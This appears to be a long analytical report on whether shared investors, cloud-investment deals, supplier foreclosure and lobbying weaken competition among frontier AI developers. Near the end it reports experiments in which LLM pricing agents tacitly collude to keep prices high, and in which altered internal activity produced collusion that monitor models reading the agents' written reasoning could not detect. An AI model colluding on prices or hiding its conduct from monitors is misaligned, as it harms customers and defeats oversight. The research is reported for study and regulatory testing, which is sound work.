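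This makes some sense, since one large shareholder can have a lot of influence when all the others are tiny. But those 800 people together own four-fifths of the firm and want it to compete. O'Brien helped create the theory, yet *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (O'Brien, 2019) says that how ownership turns into control is unsettled. Economists have tried other assumptions, such as giving index funds less control than their shares would imply. *A Nash-in-Nash model of corporate control and oligopolistic competition under common ownership* (Vravosinos) models another way that shareholders with different holdings could divide control.

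Vives reports that average profit weights among the 1,500 largest American companies doubled from about 0.35 in 1985 to 0.70 in 2015. These figures depend on the assumption of proportional control. They are evidence that owners' holdings overlap more than they used to, but not that managers now value a dollar of a rival's profit at 70 cents.

Critics such as Lambert also ask why a company's managers would side with diversified institutions over the shareholders who own most of the stock and want the company to maximise its own profit. The Investment Company Institute (2025), the fund industry's trade association, argued in a court brief that funds own the shares, not fund managers, who owe separate duties to clients with different aims. By its account, a fund manager may run one fund that holds only Amazon's competitors and another that holds everything, so it has no single interest to promote.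 The institute was defending its members, but Merritt Fox and Menesh Patel, whom it cites, also concluded in 2022 that common ownership probably has little effect on company managers' incentives.

Both objections apply strongly to the idea that 95 venture investors have softened the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. If Anthropic's founders have all the control and own nothing in its competitors, the formula gives Anthropic a profit weight of zero on each competitor, however many investors the companies share.

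These objections apply less to Google's stake in Anthropic. Google's managers don't have to obey an outside fund or guess what diversified shareholders want, because Anthropic's success increases the value of Alphabet's own assets. But a profit weight equal to the stake is closer to an upper limit than a prediction. Alphabet's chief executive may consider the stake when deciding how much to spend on Gemini, but the people who price and sell Gemini may have targets that depend only on Gemini.

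## Does the evidence show that shared owners soften competition?

Economists have mostly looked for the effects of shared ownership in industries where prices and shareholdings are public. Their results for large listed companies conflict. The clearest evidence that a shared investor can hold back a competitor comes from drug-development start-ups, which depend on venture capital. None of these studies covers frontier AI developers, so applying their findings to Anthropic or OpenAI means judging how similar the industries are.

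### Airline fares

The research took off after *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) linked shared ownership to higher American air fares. Airlines are convenient to study because each route is a separate market, and the overlap between owners differs from route to route. The paper calculated the part of the MHHI that comes from shared ownership for each route and quarter, and found that when it rose on a route, fares tended to rise too. This part averaged about 2,000 points in 2014, according to *Common Ownership*, a review by Ederer and Tecu (2025). At the time, American authorities presumed that a merger was harmful if it added more than 200 points in an already concentrated market.

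However, investors may buy airline shares because they expect fares to rise, which would produce the same pattern. To deal with this, Azar and colleagues used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another fund manager, Barclays Global Investors. Both managers held airline shares, so the deal put stakes in competing airlines under one owner for reasons unrelated to air fares. It raised common ownership more on some routes than on others, so they could compare the routes. The business school magazine IESE Insight reports that the purchase raised fares by 10 to 12 percent on certain routes.

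The purchase came during the financial crisis, which makes before-and-after comparisons risky. *A Critical Review of the Common Ownership Literature* (Gerardi, Lowry and Schenone, 2023) describes work by Lewellen and Lowry on studies that used the same purchase to compare whole industries. The companies with more common ownership after the deal were, on average, already growing faster before it, and they did better after the crisis. Azar and colleagues avoid most of this problem by comparing routes within one industry, but some routes may also have recovered faster than others.

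### Market shares on both sides of the equation

The longest dispute is about the main statistical test, which has roughly this form:

log(fare) = α × (ownership term of the MHHI) + η × HHI + other factors

A positive α is supposed to show that shared ownership raises fares. But the ownership term multiplies each profit weight by the two airlines' market shares, which depend on fares because passengers prefer cheaper flights. A change in fares can therefore change the ownership term even if nobody buys or sells stock.

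Suppose three airlines, A, B and C, have 40, 40 and 20 percent of a route. A and B have overlapping owners and give each other's profits a weight of 0.5, while C has separate owners. The ownership term is 0.5 × 40 × 40, counted once for A's weight on B and once for B's weight on A, which gives 1,600. If C cuts its fares and takes half of B's passengers, the shares become 40, 20 and 40 percent. The ownership term falls to 800, while the HHI stays at 3,600. In the test, lower fares would then appear alongside lower measured common ownership, although the owners have not changed.

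Kennedy, O'Brien, Song and Waehrer raised this objection in 2017. When they estimated a full model of the market, with a measure of ownership that leaves out market shares, the effect on fares disappeared. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022), in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, tried to separate the ownership term into market shares and investors' ownership and control, and concluded that the correlation with fares came from market shares, not from ownership or control. Their results also depended on how they measured investors' control and what they assumed about control during an airline's bankruptcy.

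Bankruptcy matters because index funds stop holding an airline that drops out of the index. BlackRock's *Common Ownership Data Is Incorrect* (2019) alleges that the original study credited its funds with 4.35 percent of American Airlines when they held less than 0.09 percent, and that similar errors affected 28 of the 56 quarters. BlackRock has an interest in discrediting the study, but its complaint is specific enough for others to check.

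Azar and colleagues have defended their result several times. Their *A Refutation of 'Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects'* argues that a test designed by Dennis and colleagues to hold market shares fixed fails to do so. Airlines enter and leave routes, and the resulting gaps in the data make the supposedly fixed measure move in the opposite direction to market shares. Dennis and colleagues have published a response. Ederer and Tecu add that the final version of the critique dropped several claims from earlier drafts.

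Later studies have mostly avoided the disputed test. Ederer and Tecu cite two that modelled airline competition directly and still found an effect. One of them, by Azar and Ribeiro, found that airlines give their rivals' profits some weight, but much less than their owners' holdings would imply. That seems more believable than either the original estimate or no effect. In January 2025, Azar and Vives reported that common ownership by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street was associated with lower fares, while common ownership by other shareholders was associated with higher ones. This fits their theory that investors with shares across the whole economy have less to gain from high prices in one industry.

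Studies of other industries have linked common ownership to higher hospital prices and lower interest on bank deposits, but Grundl and Gramlich found no significant link for deposits.

### Breakfast cereal

Another approach is to test which theory of managers' behaviour best explains the prices they set. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) did this with supermarket scanner data in *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry*. They compared a model in which each cereal maker maximises only its own profit with one in which it also values its rivals' profits, weighted according to its owners' shareholdings.

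Outsiders can't see what a box of cereal costs to make. Suppose a box sells for $4. Given how customers respond to prices, the own-profit model might imply a markup of $1.20 and a cost of $2.80, while the common-ownership model implies a markup of $1.70 and a cost of $2.30. Either could be true. Now suppose investors trade shares in a way that raises the profit weights, but the price stays at $4. The common-ownership model predicts a bigger markup, so it can fit the price only if the cost fell at the same time. Share trades don't make cereal cheaper to produce, so a model that fits the data only through many such coincidences is probably wrong.

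The own-profit model fitted the data better. Backus and colleagues also calculated that common ownership could have had a large effect on prices if managers had fully acted on it, so there was a large potential effect for the test to detect. Ederer and Tecu point out that the cereal data don't rule out companies giving their rivals' profits a small weight. Even so, the result is good evidence against calculating a profit weight of 0.7 from a list of shareholders and assuming that managers apply it.

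### Executive pay and other channels

If managers do respond to shared owners, executive pay may be one reason. Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz (2023) estimated that a chief executive's wealth was 10.5 percent less sensitive to the company's value at the 75th percentile of common ownership than at the 25th.

They also looked at what happened when a company's competitor joined the S&P 500 index. Index funds then buy the competitor's shares, which increases the overlap between the two companies' owners without any decision by the first company. Pay became less sensitive to performance after these events too. Gerardi and colleagues object that the comparison companies came from other industries, which may have had different prospects. They also cite the lawyer David Walker's argument that a board has little short-term influence over a chief executive's total wealth. Boards have more control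 over bonuses for beating competitors, and those have become more common. *Executive Incentives Under Common Ownership* finds that such bonuses are associated with the stakes that the three biggest index-fund managers hold directly in a company, but finds no significant association with common ownership.

There is some evidence of direct pressure. Ederer and Tecu describe 30 cases, collected by Shekita, in which common owners intervened in companies. In some, investors used earnings calls to urge airlines to limit capacity. In another, the three big index-fund managers voted against the activist investor Nelson Peltz, who reportedly wanted faster revenue growth at DuPont. These cases show that common owners sometimes have a chance to discourage competition, but they might oppose Peltz or excess capacity for other reasons.

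In *The Strategies of Anticompetitive Common Ownership*, the law professors Hemphill and Kahan reviewed the ways shared owners might soften competition. They noted that nobody had tested some of the most discussed ones, including investors organising a cartel. They thought "selective omission" more plausible, where investors press for changes that help their whole portfolio and stay silent about changes that would help one company at another's expense. Institutional investors themselves gain little from a higher portfolio value, so they have little reason to risk anything more blatant.

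### Rival drug start-ups with the same investor

Venture capital firms are a closer comparison for AI developers than index funds. They usually take a board seat, and a start-up may not survive if they refuse to give it more money. Gerardi and colleagues doubt that index funds weaken competition, but they accept that the questionable assumptions behind the theory that shared owners soften competition nearly always hold for venture investors.

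Li, Liu and Taylor's *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (2019) examined 1,045 drug projects at 481 American start-ups. All the projects had reached Phase I, the first trials in people. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that 39 percent of the start-ups shared a venture investor with a close competitor.

Li and colleagues studied what start-ups did after a competitor made progress on a closely related drug. That news might lead any start-up to give up, because it makes the start-up's own drug less promising, so the researchers compared start-ups that shared an investor with the competitor to start-ups that didn't. Those with a shared investor were less likely to advance their own drug and less likely to receive more venture money. When the shared investor withdrew, other venture firms often failed to replace it.

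In one case, the venture firm NEA backed two companies with obesity drugs, Intarcia and Rhythm. After Rhythm's drug moved into Phase II in December 2012, NEA stopped funding Intarcia, which abandoned its obesity drug and turned to diabetes.

Li and colleagues found signs that investors had two reasons for doing this. The effects were stronger where research was expensive, which suggests investors wanted to avoid paying for the same work twice. They were also stronger where the drugs used similar technology and had few other competitors, which suggests investors wanted more market power for the surviving drug. Larger stakes also made the effects stronger.

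Avoiding duplication can be good for the public. Taylor argues that companies in a patent race spend more on research than is useful to society, and that a shared investor can prevent some of this waste. Drug categories with more common ownership produced more approved drugs per dollar of venture money. But Li and colleagues don't treat this as proof of cause and effect, and the measure doesn't count the lower prices that a second drug might have brought.

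Investors choose which start-ups to fund, so start-ups that share an investor may differ from others in ways that affect their success. Li and colleagues tried to correct for this by using the distance between start-ups to predict whether they would share an investor. The correction is imperfect because start-ups in the same city also hire from the same pool of scientists.

### Start-ups that benefit

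Other research on venture capital points the opposite way. *Common Venture Capital Investors and Startup Growth* (Eldar and Grennan, 2023) uses changes in state law to study about 15,000 start-ups from 1995 to 2018. A venture investor who sits on a company's board may be liable for passing one of that company's business opportunities to another start-up. Between 2000 and 2016, eight states started letting companies waive this liability, which made it safer for an investor to back several start-ups in the same industry.

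After the change, start-ups incorporated in those states became 11.8 percentage points more likely to share an investor with another start-up in their industry. Eldar and Grennan used the law changes to estimate that having a shared investor led to 1.14 additional rounds of funding, in a sample where the median start-up raised two. Start-ups with shared investors also failed less often, and more of them went public or found a buyer.

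Directors seem to explain most of the benefit. A start-up with a shared investor had 1.8 more venture directors on its board, and the effects were close to zero for start-ups with no venture director. A director who knows several companies in an industry can pass on expertise or direct an opportunity to whichever company can use it best. Such a director can also soften competition. Ederer and Tecu cite work by Gopalan, Li and Zaldokas, who found that a company's prices and profit margins rose after it began to share a director with a competitor.

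Eldar and Grennan measured how well start-ups did, not how hard they competed. Start-ups with a shared investor were more likely to sell themselves to another company in that investor's portfolio. This counts as a success for the start-up, but it can leave customers with one fewer company to choose from. Eldar and Grennan also acknowledge that they can't rule out other differences between the states, and shared investment may already have been rising before the laws changed.

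### Why the start-up studies disagree

Part of the answer is that the studies define competitors differently. Two obesity drugs are direct competitors. Eldar and Grennan define industries much more broadly. Their example of related companies includes a box for renting films online and a short-video website, and an investor can help both without hurting either.

Leccese (2025), in *Strategic Investment in Competitors*, used narrower categories, sorting 33,796 technology start-ups into about 200 niches, such as mobile content, and treating start-ups in the same niche as potential competitors. The outcome depended on which start-up the investor had backed first. Start-ups that joined a portfolio already containing a competitor raised at least 48 percent more venture capital than start-ups with no such link. The investor's first start-up in the niche became about 11 percentage points less likely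 to raise money in any given year, compared with an average chance of 25 percent, in the estimates that correct best for differences in quality. When the investor backed both companies in the same year, both benefited.

Leccese's explanation is that investors learn from their first investment and pick a better company the second time. They then have reason to favour the better company, especially if the two compete closely. Suppose an investor owns two start-ups with independent 30 and 60 percent chances of success. A start-up that succeeds alone is worth $100 million to the investor, but if both succeed, they compete away all their profits. Funding both is then worth $54 million on average, while funding only the stronger one is worth $60 million. The investor does better by closing the weaker one, even if its research costs nothing, but the chance that at least one start-up produces a working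 product falls from 72 to 60 percent.

If two successful start-ups would instead divide the market and be worth $50 million each, funding both is worth $72 million, so the investor keeps both. This difference helps reconcile the studies, because drug companies often race for the same patents, while two software companies can usually find different customers. The effect Leccese measured on first start-ups was about half the size of the effect on lagging drug projects. He describes his findings as strong evidence of different outcomes but not definitive estimates of cause and effect, since investors and start-ups choose each other.

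### Keeping competitors out

Shared owners might also affect whether a competitor enters a market. When a drug's legal protection ends, other companies can sell cheap generic copies. Newham, Seldeslachts and Banal-Estañol (2025) found that generic makers were significantly less likely to enter a market when they had more owners in common with the maker of the original drug. Gerakos and Xie studied an earlier stage, when a generic maker challenges the original patent in court. They found that the two sides were more likely to settle if institutional investors owned shares in both, and a settlement can delay the generic drug.

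Airlines may behave similarly. Ederer and Tecu report that Ruiz-Pérez (2019) found that the best-fitting model was one in which airlines considered shared owners when deciding whether to enter a route, but then set fares to maximise their own profits. If so, studies of prices among existing competitors could miss most of the harm.

Owners could also more plausibly influence entry than fares. A chief executive sets thousands of fares without consulting shareholders, but a decision to enter a new market is rare, expensive and likely to reach the board.

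### What the reviews conclude

Gerardi and colleagues found that most published studies report some statistically significant effect of common ownership, but concluded that the studies with the most credible methods provide little evidence of weaker competition. Many of the other studies used comparisons with the weaknesses that Lewellen and Lowry identified. But when Gerardi and colleagues wrote, only two published papers had used the improved methods, which is too few to settle the question for the whole economy. One found that common ownership led to more competition and product development, and the other was about insider trading.

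Ederer and Tecu are more sympathetic to the claim in their September 2025 review. They describe evidence of harm in several industries but acknowledge that the results are still disputed. They also cite an estimate by Ederer and Pellegrino that common ownership cost the American economy between 3.5 and 13.2 percent of the total benefit from trade in 2021, depending on how much influence large owners have. The model behind the estimate assumes that managers respond to their owners' other holdings, so the estimate can't be evidence that they do.

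Neither review is neutral. Two people who wrote the sceptical review also wrote the airline critique with Dennis, and Ederer and Tecu, who worked on the other review, helped write the pay study and the original airline study. Both reviews accept that venture investors influence the start-ups they own, and this agreement is therefore more informative than their disagreement about index funds.

### How far the results carry over to AI

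The 95 or so investors that Anthropic and OpenAI share have less power over the two companies than venture investors usually have over a startup. NEA could damage Intarcia because Intarcia needed its money. Anthropic and OpenAI each have hundreds of backers, and Anthropic can now sell shares to the public. If Sequoia refused to give either company more money, somebody else would probably provide it. Few of the shared investors have a seat on either board, and Eldar and Grennan found little effect of any kind when a shared investor had no board seat. Leccese would not count Sequoia as a shared investor, because he includes only the investor that led a company's first venture round and ignores pairs of investments made more than four years apart, as Sequoia's were.

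A new developer trying to reach the frontier is in a weaker position, because many of the funds that could supply the billions it needs already own shares in the leaders. The drug studies are most relevant here, because they found the largest effects where research was expensive and competitors were few. The research on generic drugs also suggests looking for companies that never entered the market, though these are much harder to detect than price changes.

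Google's stake in Anthropic is even less like the cases in these studies. NEA owned part of two start-ups and had no obesity drug of its own. Google owns all of Gemini, so even with its stake in Anthropic, it gains about 87 cents from each dollar of profit that moves from Anthropic to Gemini. If only one could succeed, Google would want it to be Gemini. Research on index funds and airlines also can't show how Google or Amazon would use its position as a supplier of computing power to Anthropic.

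Studies of prices are of limited use here because the leading developers compete mainly to have the most capable model. Ederer and Tecu describe research by Antón and colleagues that found evidence that common ownership reduced innovation between companies with similar products and increased it between companies with similar technology, as López and Vives predicted. Frontier developers are similar in both respects.

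The drug studies also measure efficiency in a way that leaves out whether companies can check each other's power. An investor who stops a second company from repeating the same research saves money, and approved drugs per dollar may rise. But in AI, the ability to do the same research allows the second company to check the first.

For now, investors with stakes in both leading developers have good reason to keep funding both. Customers use models from several companies, and a developer that falls behind can catch up within months, so both developers are worth owning. That could change if automated research gave one developer a lasting lead. The other would then be worth much less to its investors, and they would be most tempted to stop funding it when the public most needed a rival to the leader.

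## How can funding, supply deals and political influence fix an open market?

A market can stop being open even if it still has four or five well-known AI developers. The developers may depend on investors who also sell them computing power, or on a rival that controls how they reach customers. Their pricing software may learn to avoid price wars. Companies that profit from these conditions have a reason to spend money to keep the rules as they are.

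### One dollar around the loop

Suppose a cloud company invests $1 in an AI developer, which agrees to spend 80 cents of it on the cloud company's computing services. Providing those services costs the cloud company 50 cents in chips, electricity and staff. It has paid out $1.50 and received 80 cents back, so its shares in the developer cost it a net 70 cents, while a pension fund would pay the full dollar for the same shares. The cloud company also reports 80 cents of revenue. Part of the 50 cents goes to a chipmaker such as Nvidia, which may also have invested in the developer.

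The cloud company gains this 30-cent advantage only if the developer would otherwise have bought computing power elsewhere. With that advantage, the cloud company can afford to outbid ordinary investors. A smaller cloud company without billions to invest may lose the developer's business even if its service is better.

If later investors pay more for the developer's shares, the cloud company can also report a profit on its stake without selling any shares. Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, puts Amazon's gain on Anthropic at $16.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Alphabet's similar gains at about $28.7 billion.

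Keeping a customer away from competitors can itself be a motive for a deal. Sharma quotes internal Microsoft emails that became public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical" that a breakthrough was close, but his worst case was that OpenAI would leave Microsoft's cloud for Amazon's and then share a big innovation with Microsoft's competitors.

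### What the FTC found

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. FTC staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The staff removed many company names and did not judge whether anyone had broken the law.

The partnerships required developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. Anthropic had reportedly committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google, which had invested $2.55 billion. One cloud company noted that it was taking little risk, because it could resell the computing capacity or use it internally if the developer ran out of money.

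FTC staff found documents suggesting that several companies saw the investments and the cloud contracts as linked, although at least one cloud company said publicly that its investment and contract were separate and that different teams had negotiated them. One cloud company's list of strategic reasons for its partnership began with the opportunity to win a large cloud commitment.

A better defence is that the developers benefited from discounted computing power, technical support and access to the cloud companies' business customers at a time when chips were scarce. Smaller developers had more trouble getting computing power. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of it but couldn't sign long contracts.

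Some partnership terms made it harder for developers to compete or leave. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. At least one partnership effectively prevented a developer from releasing a model on its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. Moving between clouds was also slow. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later.

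The investors had some influence over the developers even without controlling them. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. One person sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years. Microsoft also had an observer seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in 2024.

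Cloud companies also learned a lot about developers that competed with them. One saw weekly revenue trends and updates about its partner's customers. In at least one partnership, engineers could work inside the other company, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for transferring technology. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs.

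Executives at one cloud company agreed in a meeting that it made no sense to pay twice for generative AI when they had already invested in a developer. This is close to what the economic theory of cross-ownership predicts. But in other documents, a cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive, which suggests the opposite. All three cloud companies in the study were still developing their own models despite their investments.

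Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now the agency's chair, voted to publish the study but objected to its section on possible harm to competition. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement*, Ferguson (2025) called that section speculation because the staff had spent less than a year studying only three partnerships. That is a fair criticism of the predictions, but it doesn't apply to the contract terms and internal documents the staff found.

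Some of those terms have since loosened. *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026) describes how Microsoft was first OpenAI's exclusive supplier, then had a right of first refusal, which it gave up in October 2025. By then OpenAI had found other investors and suppliers, so it was in a better position to negotiate.

### Anthropic's commitments in 2026

Anthropic's spending commitments to cloud companies are now much larger than the ones the FTC examined. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the computing capacity, but only as the suppliers deliver it.

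These commitments are far larger than what the investors have put in. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic by October 2026 and Google about $23 billion. Most of the money will therefore have to come from customers or new investors, which makes the current deals less "circular" than the early ones. Anthropic's revenue was already $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

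Large commitments can still keep new suppliers out. If Anthropic spends less with Amazon than it promised, it has to pay the difference, and NDTV Profit reports that it can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. If a developer has promised a cloud company $10 billion a year but needs only $8 billion of computing power, it can use another $2 billion worth at no extra cost, so a new supplier couldn't win that extra work even at a very low price. Anthropic probably has little spare capacity now, because computing power is scarce, and it has divided its commitments among several suppliers, but the problem would be worse if demand fell.

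The investors' money also comes with conditions. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion that it will release as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Another $20 billion from Google depends on performance targets.

Chip suppliers lend money too. Anthropic has $161.2 billion in equipment leases with Broadcom. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that $42 billion of notes cover rent on the chips. The 9 percent annual interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash, and at that rate a debt doubles in about eight years. Anthropic has also agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing power from SpaceX's AI division, a direct competitor.

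Anthropic also sells Claude through the cloud companies, which bill the customers, keep a fee and pass on the rest. Anthropic's payments to cloud companies and other resellers were $2.7 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Anthropic told investors that the cloud companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" and could favour their own models.

### When a supplier gives its competitors worse service

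Foreclosure doesn't require a supplier to refuse a sale. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models a company that sells access to its AI model and also sells an application built on that model, such as a coding assistant. It can give competing applications slower responses or fewer features. This wins customers for its own application, but it also drives away some competitors that were paying for access. In the model, the company treats competitors worse when:

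α × m × s₀ × (1 − s₀ + s) > p × ρ × η ÷ q

The left side is what the company gains from its own application. α is how much an application's quality depends on the AI model, *m* is the company's profit margin on its application, s₀ is that application's market share and *s* is the share of each competing application. The right side is what the company loses in access fees. *p* is the price of access, ρ is the chance that a competitor enters the market, *q* is the quality of service the competitor gets, and η is how strongly its decision to enter depends on that quality.

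For example, suppose α is 0.6, the margin is 2, access costs 0.5, ρ and *q* are both 0.8, and η is 0.5. The company's application has 40 percent of the market and each competitor has 20 percent. The left side is then 0.384 and the right side is 0.25, so the company profits by giving competitors worse service. If competitors could easily switch to another AI model, η might be 1 and the right side 0.5, and the company would then lose money by treating them worse.

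These numbers are invented, and a full solution would calculate the market shares and quality instead of assuming them. But the example shows why competition between AI models protects the companies that build on them. Besanson notes that software for sending requests to several AI models makes discrimination less profitable. The economic model has only one supplier, though, so it can't show what happens when several suppliers give competing applications worse service.

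Suppliers can also discriminate by having an assistant direct users towards its owner's products, or by keeping a stronger model for selected customers. Besanson gives the example of Anthropic, which in April 2026 released Claude Opus 4.7 generally but gave only selected organisations access to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. Competition among generally available models doesn't reduce the advantage of having access to a much better one. Anthropic restricted Mythos because it was unusually good at hacking, which is a legitimate reason. But a safety restriction can still put excluded companies at a disadvantage, so a regulator would have to look at who gets access and why.

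Besanson's rough comparison of four suppliers suggests that Google and OpenAI have the most reason to discriminate. Anthropic has little reason to do so in consumer products but more in programming tools, where its Claude Code competes with products built on Claude. The comparison relies partly on Besanson's judgement, so it is more useful as a guide to where to look for misconduct than as evidence of it.

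### WhatsApp and rival assistants

Several competition authorities have acted against Meta for restricting rivals' access to WhatsApp, a sales channel it owns. Meta has its own assistant, Meta AI, and it introduced terms for businesses using WhatsApp that restricted AI assistants from other companies. In January 2026 Brazil's authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms, according to Vaithyanathan. Italy's authority also ordered a suspension, and Türkiye's told Meta to admit other companies' chatbots on equal terms while it investigated.

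In the European Union, the dispute was over the fee Meta set for competing assistants to operate on WhatsApp. The European Commission found that this policy amounted to a ban, and in June 2026 it ordered Meta to restore free access as an interim measure. Italy closed its own case when the Commission extended its investigation to cover Italy.

The European order is temporary and doesn't settle whether Meta broke the law. Competing assistants can also reach people through their own apps, so the harm depends on how many people would use an assistant only if it were already in WhatsApp. Still, the case shows why a rule that only requires access is not enough, since a company can technically allow competitors in but charge them so much that they stay out.

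### Nvidia

Nvidia sells most of the processors that train and run AI models, so its decisions affect nearly every developer. At the end of 2025 it paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running models. The Spokesman-Review's *Nvidia's $20 billion Groq deal queried by Warren, Blumenthal* reports that Groq's chief executive, Jonathan Ross, and most of its software engineers and hardware designers joined Nvidia. This was a licence-and-hire deal, in which a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff without buying it. Groq didn't submit the deal for antitrust review.

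The Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia that the deal seemed designed "to evade scrutiny by antitrust regulators". Nvidia replied that it "did not acquire Groq", which remained an independent business. Both sides have a point. Nvidia paid nearly three times Groq's last valuation of $7 billion, which is a lot for a licence that Groq could also sell to others. But Groq still sells cloud computing, and in August 2026 it announced it was raising $350 million, partly from Nvidia. The deal's effect on competition depends mainly on whether Groq can still design chips that threaten Nvidia's after losing most of its designers.

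The Justice Department opened an investigation soon after the companies announced the deal, and it has sent Nvidia a formal demand for information. Two people with knowledge of the inquiry told The Indian Express that the department might fine Nvidia but probably wouldn't reverse the deal. Nvidia called Groq "a prime example of the American system working as designed". Ferguson said in January 2026 that the FTC had also begun to examine whether companies use such deals to avoid review.

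Nvidia also plans to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, for $12.93 billion. It expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. NDTV reported in October that Justice Department officials have asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI. Open-weight models limit the leading developers' power because people can download them, and many do so through Hugging Face. An owner that wanted to favour its own chips could make models for other chips harder to find or use. Nvidia has said that Hugging Face will continue to work with a range of chip, cloud and AI companies.

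In a separate part of the inquiry, officials have looked into whether Nvidia unfairly offered customers more AI chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. When chips are scarce, such an offer could work like a hidden discount. If a larger allocation would earn a customer an extra $20 million, a competing maker of equally good networking equipment would have to charge $20 million less than Nvidia to win the order. Nvidia declined to comment on the allegation.

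The department has also examined Nvidia's purchases of Run:ai, whose software helps AI chips run more efficiently, and SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. Nvidia has promised to keep SchedMD's software open. The wider investigation began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump.

In November, the Justice Department was still reviewing the Hugging Face purchase and the Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating Nvidia's accounting, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia's accounting is focus of US SEC investigation, sources say* (2026). The SEC's exact concern was unclear. Nvidia also finances its customers, and Open Magazine's *Nvidia's AI Financing Deals May Face Tighter US Scrutiny Over Financial Stability* (2026) reports concerns that supplier-backed purchases could exaggerate demand and leave companies with too much debt. Colette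 Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company would become more selective about such deals. Investigations often end without action, and these may too.

### Pricing agents that avoid price wars

Companies increasingly let AI agents make business decisions, including what to charge. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested two agents built on a small DeepSeek model. Each ran a separate company in a simulated market and chose its price 300 times. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own company's profit and didn't mention collusion. The product cost $1 to make, and the researchers calculated that the price would be $1.473 if each company chose its most profitable response to the other's price, or $1.925 if they acted as a monopoly.

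The agents started near the competitive price but averaged $1.669. They earned 44 percent of the extra profit a monopoly would have made. This is tacit collusion, in which companies keep prices high without agreeing to do so. It is largely legal, partly because lawmakers assumed people would find it hard to sustain.

Telling the agents not to collude raised the average price to $1.90 but reduced their profit. Adding a definition of a cartel raised the price to $2.068, more than a monopolist would charge. The small model was apparently making mistakes, so a high price alone doesn't prove collusion. The same instructions worked better on OpenAI's more capable GPT-5.4.

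The researchers also changed the DeepSeek model's internal activity directly. Depending on the change, the agents behaved almost competitively or colluded more than in any other test. Other AI models that read the agents' written reasoning couldn't tell the difference. A regulator who relied on the written reasoning could miss the collusion, so the researchers recommend testing agents' behaviour before companies use them.

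Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) found similar behaviour in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, where agents chose how much to produce and invest instead of setting prices. The agents usually made good decisions against opponents that followed fixed competitive strategies, but they produced too little when they competed with each other, and the price sometimes reached about twice the competitive level. (The abstract gives a price up to 200 percent above the competitive level, but the main text gives 200 percent of that level.) Prices returned to normal when the researchers made the few largest companies respond competitively to the market.

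Real markets have more competitors than the experiments, changing demand and customers who negotiate, all of which could make tacit collusion harder. But the same few companies can also compete for years, which makes collusion easier. The experiments are a reason to test pricing agents, but they don't show that AI companies already use them to keep prices high.

Concentration among AI developers could make the problem worse elsewhere in the economy. If most airlines or supermarkets used pricing agents built on the same two or three models, the agents might respond to each other in similar ways. Collusion would be hard to prove because the companies might never have made an agreement. A 2025 California law makes it easier to sue for collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy.

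### Influence over the rules

Concentration gives companies more reason to seek political influence, which Zingales argues protects market power. Suppose a rule would cost an industry $1 billion a year in profit. A company that earns 80 percent of the industry's profit would lose $800 million, so it would have good reason to spend heavily to oppose it. If 100 equal companies shared the loss, each would lose $10 million and might hope that the others would pay for the lobbying.

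A powerful company may also support regulation that its competitors can't afford. A testing requirement that costs $200 million a year would take about 0.3 percent of revenue at a company with $65 billion in sales, but it could bankrupt a start-up. The requirement might still be worth having for safety. Support from large companies is therefore poor evidence that a rule serves the public or that it was meant to exclude competitors.

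The AI industry has spent openly on American elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that began with more than $100 million in commitments and opposes strict state regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger AI safeguards. Money from competing developers therefore went to opposite sides, which makes it harder for any one company to dictate regulation. This protection is weaker where the developers' interests coincide. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI both depend on investment from cloud companies, so neither has an obvious reason to campaign against such investment.

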